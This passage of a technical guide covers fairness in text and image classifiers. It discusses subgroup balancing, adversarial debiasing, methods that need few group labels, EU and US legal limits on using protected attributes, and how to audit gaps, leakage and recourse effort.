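Models can learn from such combinations. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits assigned to two artificial groups. They turned some corner pixels white, so that each corner was white equally often in both groups. But 80% of the images with both left-hand corners white belonged to one group. In the models' predictions, that share rose to 92%. Measuring one pixel at a time showed no amplification.

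They studied combinations of labels that the model predicts, such as objects in a photograph, rather than combinations of protected attributes. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but together they appear more often with women, who are unloading laundry or dishes. The researchers also found that methods for reducing bias in single labels can increase it in combinations. The same could happen with protected attributes, so a developer who balances gender and economic status separately should still check all four groups.

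### What an empty subgroup does

When a subgroup is empty, the within-class weight $n_y/(|G|\,n_{y,g})$ is undefined and upsampling has no examples to copy. Code that skips the subgroup will run, but it cannot remove the skew, because that requires the group to have the same share in every class. A group missing from one class would have to be removed from all of them.

Downsampling fails more visibly when a subgroup is empty. If it cuts every group in a class to the size of the smallest, it removes the whole class. If it also preserves the class shares or aims at joint balance, it removes the whole training set, as Han and colleagues point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*.

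FairBatch can fail even when a subgroup has members, because some training batches may contain none of them. In the same study, FairBatch gave no results on two versions of Bios in which the researchers had strongly reversed the original imbalances ($\alpha$ = 1.75 and 2 under joint balance). A possible fix is to keep a running average of each subgroup's loss and update it only when a batch contains members of that subgroup.

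*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness* does report FairBatch results on Bios with four groups. The table uses the gap measure of Han and colleagues and their 5% limit on lost accuracy, both described earlier.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 81.5 | 44.5 ± 3.0 |
| FairBatch | 80.6 | 38.2 ± 2.0 |
| One adversary | 77.2 | 38.0 ± 2.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 78.1 | 37.4 ± 1.9 |
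| Augmented discriminator | 77.6 | 36.3 ± 2.6 |
| A separate adversary for each occupation | 77.6 | 34.5 ± 4.6 |

FairBatch narrowed the gap about as much as a single adversary while losing much less accuracy. The separate adversaries did surprisingly well, given that the one for rappers was trained on only 221 people. But their gap varied the most between runs, so their lead over the augmented discriminator may be due to chance. The comparison did not include upsampling with fixed rates.

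### Remedies for tiny subgroups

A subgroup's small share of the data is not necessarily a problem if the subgroup still contains many records. In the bank data that Yalcin and colleagues used, older customers' fraudulent records were only 0.15% of the training set, but there were 1,332 of them. A model can learn far more from that many distinct records than from two biographies.

When there are very few distinct examples, the simplest remedy is to balance only partly. A developer can cap the number of copies, for example at ten. Another option is to use the square root of the usual ratio between groups, or to stop halfway to equality by setting $\alpha = 0.5$ in the earlier formula for group shares. For the two female rappers from less wealthy countries, these rules give:

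| Rule | Weight relative to a man from a wealthy country | The two women's share of the class's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 0.9% |
| At most ten copies | 10 | 4% |
| Square root | 9 | 6% |
| Halfway to equality | 21 | 13% |
| Full balance | 83 | 25% |

The cap affects only the smallest group here, and the other three become equal. The square root and the halfway rule leave some skew among all four. After applying any of these rules, a developer should rescale the weights to restore the size of the class. The best cap has to be found by tuning, since none of the experiments on Bios tested one.

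Developers can also merge groups. Ignoring economic status for rappers leaves 22 women and 199 men, so each woman's biography needs only nine copies. Merging works best if clues to gender are similar in wealthier and less wealthy countries. Occupations with enough people, such as professors, can keep all four groups. But merging hides differences between the merged groups, so women from less wealthy countries might still do worse than other women.

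Collecting new data is the only remedy that adds real information about the missing people. The new data should come from the same kind of source as the existing data. Otherwise the model can use the source as a clue, or the new examples may differ too much from the old ones to help.

Synthetic examples are a weaker substitute for real ones, especially with so few real ones to start from. Interpolating between two women's records produces only points on the line between them, however many a developer creates.

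### Fitting an adversary to partly labelled data

Missing labels are a bigger problem for resampling than for an adversary. Suppose only 28% of the nurses in Bios had gender labels. Balancing the labelled nurses and leaving the unlabelled ones unchanged would reduce women's share of the total weight only from 91% to 79%. To reach 50%, a developer would have to discard every labelled woman and count each of the roughly 316 labelled men 23 times. Training only on labelled nurses would avoid this but discard the other 72%.

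An adversary can instead learn from the labelled examples while the classifier learns from all of them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, wrote this as

$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \sum_{i \in D_{\text{main}}} L(y_i,\hat{y}_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j \in D_{\text{adv}}} L(g_j,\hat{g}_j).$$

The first dataset, $D_{\text{main}}$, needs class labels and the second, $D_{\text{adv}}$, needs group labels. The two datasets can overlap or be separate. Examples in $D_{\text{adv}}$ need both labels if the adversary takes the class into account or if its data is balanced within each class.

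The first experiment used Moji, with the dialect labels of randomly chosen training tweets hidden. With 10% of the labels, the trade-off between accuracy and the TPR gap was about as good as with all of them. With 1% of the labels, or 1,000 tweets, the adversary still reduced the gap, but accuracy was lower at any given gap.

The second test used about 31,000 tweets to train a hate speech detector, with the author's age as the protected attribute. The trade-off stayed close to that of the fully labelled version even with only 0.1% of the labels, or about 31 tweets.

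These figures understate how many labels a developer needs. Han and colleagues chose the range of adversary weights by the TPR gap on validation data, which kept its labels (8,000 tweets for Moji and about 6,700 for hate speech). They also hid training labels at random, but in practice people who disclose a trait may differ from those who don't. An adversary trained on people who disclose may miss clues that matter for the rest.

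Labels from another dataset gave weaker results. An adversary trained on author race in the hate-speech data halved the dialect gap in some sentiment models with little loss of accuracy, but the overall trade-off was worse than with 1% of Moji's own labels. The hate-speech labels recorded whether the author was white, whereas Moji's recorded dialect.

In a third task, labelling words by part of speech, the adversary learned to predict authors' ages from a large set of online reviews. Randomly chosen reviews did not clearly help. Choosing reviews by how easily a simple classifier could predict the author's age gave slightly better results. However, the accuracy gap between age groups started at only 1.74 points and fell to between 1.57 and 1.64 points among the fairest models. On a test set of 600 sentences, that change is too small to be strong evidence.

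*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness* used decoupled training for the four groups in Bios. Without it, the classifier could have learned only from the 28% of biographies with both labels.

### Inferred and wrong labels

A developer who lacks labels can predict them, but errors quickly spoil the sampling rates. Take the 1,127 male and 11,189 female nurses in Bios and suppose the gender labels are 90% accurate for both. The labels then mark 1,014 men and 1,119 women as male, so most of the "men" that upsampling repeats are women. The table shows the result of within-class balancing with labels of different accuracy:

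| Accuracy of the gender labels | True men's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 33% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 68.2% | 11% |
| No balancing | 9% |

The 68.2% figure is the accuracy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier at predicting gender after they removed names and pronouns. Labels that inaccurate would make balancing almost useless. Giving more weight to people labelled male helps only up to a point. With labels that are 90% accurate, men would still have less than half of the total weight even if the developer discarded everyone labelled female.

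Random errors affect an adversary differently. If a share $e$ of the labels in each group is wrong, and the errors do not otherwise depend on the text, the probability of a "male" label given the representation $h$ is

$$P(\text{label male} \mid h) = e + (1-2e)\,P(\text{male} \mid h).$$

If $e$ is not one half, the left side is constant only if the right side is. A representation that completely hides the noisy labels therefore also hides the true ones. The errors weaken the adversary's signal without changing its target, so a larger adversary weight may compensate.

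Predicted labels rarely have such convenient errors. A model that predicts gender from text may label male nurses as women because they write about nursing, and both methods then miss the people they are meant to help.

A method from 2025 uses predictions without turning them into sampling rates. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train one network to predict the protected attribute on a dataset that has labels for it. They then apply it to the classifier's own training texts. If $Z_a$ is that network's representation of a text and $Z_y$ the classifier's, the classifier minimises

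$$L(y,\hat{y}) + \beta\, W\bigl(p(Z_y,Z_a),\; p(Z_y)\,p(Z_a)\bigr).$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. It is zero when the two representations are independent. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily independence is weighted, much like an adversary weight.

Leteno and colleagues prove an upper bound on the effect of using predicted attributes instead of real ones. They also cite earlier warnings that such proxies can worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The penalty ignores the true class, so, like a standard adversary, it could widen the TPR gap on skewed data.

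### Methods that need few or no group labels

One way to need fewer group labels is to train the whole network on all the data, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a small balanced set. Only that set needs group labels. With BERT and 28 occupations, the last layer has about 21,500 parameters, compared with 110 million in the rest of the network. The method assumes that the frozen representation already contains good clues to the occupation, and that the original last layer just gave too much weight to misleading ones.

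The small set must still cover every subgroup. It may also give low accuracy when there are many classes, as joint downsampling did in the Bios test described earlier, although the BERT model in that test had not been trained on occupations first.

*Adversarially reweighted learning*, which Lahoti and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses no group labels. Its adversary does not predict the group. It receives the input and the true class and assigns each example a weight $w_i$, with the total weight held fixed:

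$$\min_{\text{classifier}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \sum_i w_i\, L(y_i,\hat{y}_i).$$

The adversary puts more weight on the kinds of examples for which the classifier has high loss. If male nurses have high losses and the adversary can distinguish their biographies from others, their weights rise without anyone labelling them as men. But mislabelled examples also have high losses, so on data as noisy as Moji, the adversary might raise their weights too, unless it is too simple to single them out.

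In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) look for shortcuts inside the network. At every layer, a small detector predicts whether the classifier will get an example right, without seeing the true class. If the detector succeeds, they take this as a sign that the example contains a simple, biased clue. They mark these examples, along with any that the classifier gets wrong. A second set of adversaries then learns to distinguish marked from unmarked examples at each layer, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this.

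They compared MABR with four existing methods. JTT and BLIND need no group labels. JTT trains a model once, gives more weight to the examples with high losses, and trains again. BLIND gives less weight to examples on which a detector can predict the model's success. Nullspace projection and R-LACE do need group labels and remove information about the group from the finished representation. The table shows results with BERT, averaged over five runs:

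| Method | Group labels | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Gap | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | No | 77.1 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 13.5 |
| Nullspace projection | Yes | 75.3 | 19.8 | 85.7 | 13.1 |
| R-LACE | Yes | 73.9 | 14.0 | 86.8 | 13.3 |
| JTT | No | 76.2 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 13.2 |
| BLIND | No | 75.9 | 20.2 | 82.6 | 13.6 |
| MABR | No | 76.6 | 13.7 | 85.7 | 10.1 |

MABR had the smallest gap on both datasets and lost little accuracy. Yin and colleagues conclude that it often beats methods that use group labels, but they tested only two such methods. They did not compare it with within-class balancing or an ordinary adversary, which are the obvious choices for a developer who has labels.

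One variant of MABR replaced the adversaries with a form of reweighting, giving more weight to the examples that the detectors marked. The gap was 16.8 points on the tweets and 13.1 on the biographies, larger than with the full method. However, the adversaries acted at every layer, while reweighting acted only through the final output, so the two versions differed in more than one way.

A developer using any of these methods still needs some group labels to check the result. Without them, the average loss could fall while one group is no better off, and the developer would not be able to tell.

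### What the law allows

Collecting and using group labels can be legally sensitive. EU data protection law restricts *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age fall under ordinary data protection rules. A dialect label used as a proxy for race may be a special category, depending on what it reveals about a person.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation was due to take effect three days after its publication on July 24, 2026, according to law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

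The permission is now in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. It is exceptional and covers only processing that is strictly necessary. For the systems added in 2026, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case, the developer must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively;
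- limit reuse of the data and apply strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation;
- restrict and document access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why the processing was necessary.

These conditions favour methods that need fewer labels. They also mean a developer should test synthetic data before collecting sensitive labels for upsampling. The deletion rule could complicate retraining, because a new model may need balancing again after the labels are gone. The article creates no duty to look for or correct bias in the systems added in 2026.

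In the United States, the legal question is whether using protected traits to train a model is itself discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, also forbids them to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of those traits.

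That rule most clearly threatens methods that give each group its own decision threshold. Upsampling and adversarial debiasing use the protected attribute only in training, and the finished model does not need it as an input. The statute does not specifically address using the attribute in training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court required strong evidence of legal risk before an employer could discard test results because of their racial pattern. Employers also cannot assume that wanting to reduce a TPR gap justifies using race or sex to train a hiring model.

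## Checking that the model is fairer and still accurate

An audit compares the debiased model with an untreated model trained on the same data, using test examples neither has seen. It starts with results for each subgroup, because averages can hide both improvement and harm.

### Measure every subgroup and its uncertainty

The main table needs one row per subgroup, with the number of people tested, the TPR and a confidence interval. The developer then applies the earlier formula for accuracy in a different population, first with the subgroup proportions expected when the model is in use, and then with every subgroup weighted equally.

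Comparing the two accuracies helps to explain what debiasing did. If accuracy measured with the real proportions falls but accuracy with equal weights rises, the model has probably stopped using gender as a clue to occupation. If both fall, it has probably lost useful information, for example because downsampling discarded too much data or the adversary was too strong. With many classes, the developer should also list the wrong answers each group receives, since groups with equal TPRs can still receive different kinds of wrong answers. Anyone who uses the predicted probabilities also needs to do the calibration check described earlier.

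Small subgroups make these measurements uncertain. If a model recognises a share $p$ of the $n$ people in a subgroup, the standard error of its TPR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Han and colleagues' counts imply that the Bios test set contains about 34 female rappers. A TPR of 70% for them has a standard error of 7.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either way. For the roughly 317 male rappers, it extends only 5 points. The TPR gap is therefore uncertain by about 16 points, almost entirely because there are so few women. Measuring the women's TPR to within 5 points would require about 320 female rappers.

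Noise also makes the root mean square gap look larger, because squaring stops random errors from cancelling. If a classifier's true recall were 70% for every subgroup in Bios, its true gap would be zero, but a test set with these subgroup sizes would typically show a gap of about 4 points. The smallest Bios gap in *Balancing out Bias* is 5.6 points, not far above that.

Repeating the training does not remove this error. Five runs tested on the same 34 women are all affected by whatever is unusual about those women, so the variation between runs understates the uncertainty.

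A bootstrap gives a better comparison of two models. The developer resamples each subgroup's test examples with replacement, keeping the subgroup the same size, and recomputes both models' gaps. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between the two models' gaps is an approximate confidence interval for the improvement. The developer must score both models on the same draws, because the models tend to make mistakes on the same people and those shared mistakes partly cancel.

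### Find out whose results changed

A gap can narrow in two ways:

$$\text{narrowing} = \text{rise in the worse-off group's TPR} + \text{fall in the better-off group's TPR}.$$

*Levelling down* means narrowing the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-off group instead of improving them for the other. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus et al., 2022) found a more extreme version, in which both groups end up worse off. The paper tested fairness methods on CelebA with gender as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over 13 labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses".

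The first four rows below come from networks that predict all the labels together. The last two come from networks that each predict one label, so they have their own baseline.

| Method | Better-off group's TPR (%) | Worse-off group's TPR (%) | Gap | Lowest group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment, shared network | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 | 89.5 |
| Upsampling | 67.4 | 59.7 | 7.7 | 89.1 |
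| Adversary | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 | 88.1 |
| Separate classifiers for each gender | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 | 88.9 |
| No treatment, one network per label | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on the TPR gap | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 87.9 |

Upsampling halved the TPR gap, but about two thirds of the change came from a drop in the better-off group's TPR. The worse-off group's TPR rose by 2.7 points. The penalty produced the smallest gap but lowered the worse-off group's TPR by nine points. The adversary lowered both groups' TPRs and widened the gap.

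A higher TPR is not always an improvement either. The separate classifiers raised TPR for both groups, but the lowest group accuracy fell, which means they wrongly assigned labels to more people. A model that assigned a label to everyone would have a TPR of 100% and no TPR gap between groups. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its error rate on the worst-performing group. None of the existing methods they tested improved on its own baseline by that measure.

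Accuracy on a rare label such as "eyeglasses" mostly reflects the people without glasses, so it may barely change even when the true positive rate (TPR) changes a lot. Upsampling lowered the worst group's accuracy by half a point but raised its TPR. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which mistakes matter, so an audit should report both figures.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute levelling down to the size of the networks. A large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, so the groups have equal error rates in training and a penalty on the training gap has little left to correct. The gap appears on new people because the model generalises better to one group than to the other, and this difference can't be measured on the training data. Making the model less accurate still narrows the gap, because a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

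They recommend collecting more data on the worst-performing group. They also tried generating new photographs by blending the internal codes an image generator assigns to similar photographs. When they treated each combination of gender and label as its own group and added images for whichever group did worst, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

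Some loss for the better-off group may be unavoidable. If a model recognises male surgeons partly because they are men, removing that clue will lower their TPR. A narrower gap is a warning sign if the worse-off group does no better. Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, is an example, because most of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the small group.

### Test what the representation still reveals

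The next step is to freeze the encoder and train new classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the protected attribute from its representations. The probes need training and test data with groups of equal size in every class. On the original Moji data, a probe could predict dialect with 80% accuracy just by recognising sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg therefore balanced the probe's data even when the main model had trained on skewed data.

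A developer should try both a linear and a nonlinear probe, and test them on people who were not in the adversarial training data. Accuracy well below 50% also counts as leakage, because reversing the probe's answers would give accuracy well above 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested four combinations of task and protected attribute. In all of them, not only with dialect, a probe succeeded after the adversary had failed. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50%, while the probes reached between 56.0% and 63.1%.

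Memorisation does not explain the difference. If the encoder had only learned to hide the attribute in its training examples, probes should have failed on those examples. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of that data and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. They suspect that rare words are part of the cause, because these words appear too seldom for the encoder to learn to hide the information they carry. The tweets whose dialect the probes consistently recovered did contain rarer words than the others.

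Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. On skewed tweets, probe accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% after training with one and 58.6% after training with five. With a single adversary whose hidden layer was much wider, leakage was still as high as 69.4%. On balanced tweets, the model could not learn the main task with ten adversaries.

Even when a probe can recover the protected attribute, its accuracy is a poor guide to the TPR gap. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) measured leakage and the TPR gap for eight methods in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. The table shows five of them, with leakage given as the accuracy of a nonlinear probe. The gated model receives the protected attribute as an input and trains on balanced data. The contrastive method discourages similar representations for members of the same group.

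| Method | Moji: leakage (%) | Moji: gap | Bios: leakage (%) | Bios: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Diverse adversaries | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4 | 9.4 | 98.0 | 10.5 |
| Gated model | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Contrastive method | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |

The gated model leaked the protected attribute completely, yet its gaps between groups were among the smallest. On Bios, the contrastive method leaked the least, but its gap was slightly larger than the untreated model's.

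Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two kinds of fairness, which was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bios. These coefficients are weaker evidence than the table because they rely on artificial results. Shen and colleagues fitted a distribution to each method's five runs and drew 100,000 artificial results per dataset, which add no information beyond the original eight methods.

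Measured leakage also depends on where the probe is applied. In *Diverse Adversaries*, Han and colleagues used a linear probe on Moji. A single adversary lowered leakage from the hidden layer only slightly, from 85.6% to 84.3%, but lowered leakage from the model's output from 70.1% to 61.5%. The TPR gaps in the two classes fell from 31.8 and 48.4 points to 13.0 and 28.6. Nullspace projection lowered hidden-layer leakage much further, to 66.6%, but left larger gaps of 25.1 and 40.7 points.

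Leakage and gaps differ because leakage measures whether a probe can detect the attribute in the representation, while the gap depends on how the final classifier uses the representation. The classifier may not use information that a probe detects, and it can make more errors on one group even when a probe detects nothing. Elazar and Goldberg argue that on their balanced data, hiding the attribute completely would guarantee equal opportunity. The earlier classifier with TPRs of 90% for one dialect and 60% for the other is a counterexample, because its predictions reveal nothing about dialect when both sentiments are pooled. A probe that also receives the true class would detect the difference.

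A developer who only wants equal error rates should therefore prioritize the gaps. Leakage matters in its own right if other people will store or reuse the representations.

### Choose settings without favouring one method

A *trade-off curve* is the plot of accuracy against fairness recommended earlier. To draw one, the developer trains each method at many settings, such as different values of $\lambda$ for an adversary or $\alpha$ for the group shares, and averages several runs at each setting. Each method's curve joins the settings that no other setting of that method beats on both accuracy and fairness. The *fairlib* library draws these plots.

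In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness*, Han and colleagues found that the accuracy-fairness curves of different methods overlapped heavily and sometimes crossed more than once, so the best method depends on how much accuracy the application needs.

Every method should get the same amount of tuning, measured in trained models or computing hours. Tuning can take a lot of computing time. Han and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000, and their Moji experiments covered 108 combinations of settings with five runs each, which took about 300 hours on graphics processors. A developer who tunes the adversary this much should also tune the balanced model's learning rate, stopping point and group shares.

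Choosing the fairest of many models on validation data also favours models that look fair there by chance. For example, when Han and colleagues allowed one of their adversarial methods to lose 10% of accuracy instead of 5%, the chosen model was at least as fair on validation data, because it came from a larger set of candidates. On test data, however, its gap was slightly larger (4.3 points compared with 4.1), and its accuracy was 64.2% compared with 72.4%.

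Adversarial training also needs to be repeated with several random starting points, or seeds, because its results can vary a lot between runs. In the same paper, a standard adversary on Moji averaged 68.1% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Its average gap was 7.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1.

One failed run could explain those figures. If four runs had 72.6% accuracy and a gap of about 9 points, and a fifth gave every tweet the same label, the averages and deviations would be almost exactly these. The fifth run would have 50% accuracy and a gap of zero, so it would make the method look fairer. This is an inference from the averages, but Elazar and Goldberg saw a similar collapse to 50% accuracy at $\lambda = 5$. Developers should look at each run separately and report how many failed.

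### The distance-to-optimum score

The summary score mentioned earlier, which many papers use, is the *distance to optimum* (DTO). In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues define fairness as 100 minus the gap and calculate

$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{best accuracy}}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{\text{fairness}}{\text{best fairness}}\right)^2}.$$

Distance to the optimum (DTO) measures how far a model is from the best accuracy and the best fairness, which usually come from different models. A lower DTO is better. On Moji, the best accuracy was 74.9% and the best fairness was 92.9%. The diverse adversaries reached 74.5% accuracy and 81.5% fairness, which are 0.995 and 0.877 of the best values. Their DTO is the Euclidean distance from (0.995, 0.877) to (1, 1), which is 0.123.

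The weakness is that a model's score depends on the other models in the comparison. The Bios model trained on data downsampled within classes scores 0.043 in one of the paper's tables and 0.057 in another, although its accuracy and gap are the same in both. The second comparison includes a fairer model, which moves the reference point.

This change can also alter the ranking. The table applies both reference points to three models from the paper. The 0.106 value was newly calculated with the same formula.

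| Bios model | Best accuracy 82.3%, smallest gap 7.4 | Best accuracy 82.4%, smallest gap 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling within classes | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Reweighting to equal groups overall | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| Reweighting to joint balance | 0.092 | 0.095 |

The last two models swap places, although neither has changed.

*Fair Enough* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for the plain distance, without the division by the best values. If a model's accuracy is $a$ below the reference and its distance is $r$, raising the reference accuracy by $b$ gives a new distance $r'$ with

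$$r'^2 = r^2 + 2ab + b^2.$$

Two models that were tied are no longer tied unless they are equally accurate, and the less accurate one falls behind.

Some studies use more than one reference point. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses the distance to perfect accuracy and fairness to decide when to stop training, and the distance to the best observed values to choose other settings. It lists those values, so readers can recompute the scores. Even with a fixed reference point, using DTO involves a value judgement, because it gives equal losses of accuracy and fairness about the same weight.

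Baselines also differ between papers. The untreated Moji model has a gap of 31.0 points in *Balancing out Bias* and 38.8 in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* A method that reached a gap of 15 points would remove about half of the first gap and three fifths of the second. Training settings may explain part of the difference, since *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness*, which also reports 38.8, used a learning rate 100 times higher than *Balancing out Bias*.

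The gap of 31.0 may also be an error. The untreated model in *Diverse Adversaries* has the same accuracy, 71.6%, and its gaps of 31.8 and 48.4 points have a root mean square of 41.0. The same calculation reproduces the gaps in *Balancing out Bias* for a single adversary, diverse adversaries and nullspace projection. But *Balancing out Bias* also reports a gap of 31.4 for a larger untreated network, which supports the lower figure. If 41.0 is correct, reweighting narrowed the gap on Moji by about 20 points instead of 10.

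### Symptoms and next steps

The causes below are the first ones to check, and several can occur together.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence interval for the improvement includes zero | Too few people in the smallest test subgroups | Collect more test data |
| The gap narrows but the worse-off group's TPR does not rise | Levelling down | Reduce $\lambda$, or collect more training data on that group |
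| TPR rises in both groups but accuracy falls | The model predicts the class too often | Check false positives, class sizes and the decision threshold |
| A small subgroup does much better in training than in validation | The model has memorised repeated examples | Stop earlier, limit the number of copies or downsample |
| The gap changes direction | Group shares or the adversary weight went too far | Move $\alpha$ towards 1 or reduce $\lambda$ |
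| The adversary is near 50% but a new probe does better | The adversary missed some information | Try several adversaries if the representation will be reused |
| The probe is near 50% but a gap remains | Differences within classes cancel out overall | Give the probe and the adversary the true class |
| One run has chance-level accuracy and no gap | Adversarial training failed | Reduce $\lambda$ or introduce the adversary more gradually |

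### Effort needed to change a decision

A model with equal error rates can still make it harder for one group to overturn a rejection. *Recourse* is a change that a rejected person could make to be accepted, such as paying off part of a debt. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) compared how much effort recourse takes for different groups, using five financial datasets and three kinds of model. For each rejected person in their sample, they searched for a similar record with the same protected attribute that the model would accept. They measured effort as the distance between the two records, on a scale from 0 to 1.

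Resampling often made the predictions more equal. In one test on home-equity loans, people with short credit histories had a TPR 1.33 times that of people with long ones, and resampling brought the ratio to 0.99. But averaged over the experiments, the extra effort required of the disadvantaged group rose from 0.0076 to 0.0125 with resampling and to 0.0121 with reweighting. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighting may move the decision boundary into regions with few examples of the disadvantaged group, so that its members have further to go to cross it, but they did not measure the boundary.

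Resampling borderline cases, as Kamiran and Calders proposed, did better at making the groups alike in how many features a person had to change and in how far the accepted record cleared the threshold. However, the differences between treatments on these two measures were not statistically significant. The method also over-corrected on the Adult census data, where women's TPR went from about 0.9 times men's to between 1.6 and 1.8 times.

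The increases in effort are small and come from small samples. Cavus and Yardimci examined at most 50 rejected people per group in each dataset, and only 14 in one case. They also counted a gap as zero whenever the disadvantaged group needed less effort, so chance differences could raise the average but not cancel out. In addition, each model rejects different people. If balancing leads a model to accept the disadvantaged applicants who were closest to the threshold, those still rejected will need more effort on average, even if no individual needs more than before. A lender can check for this by also comparing effort among the applicants whom both models reject.
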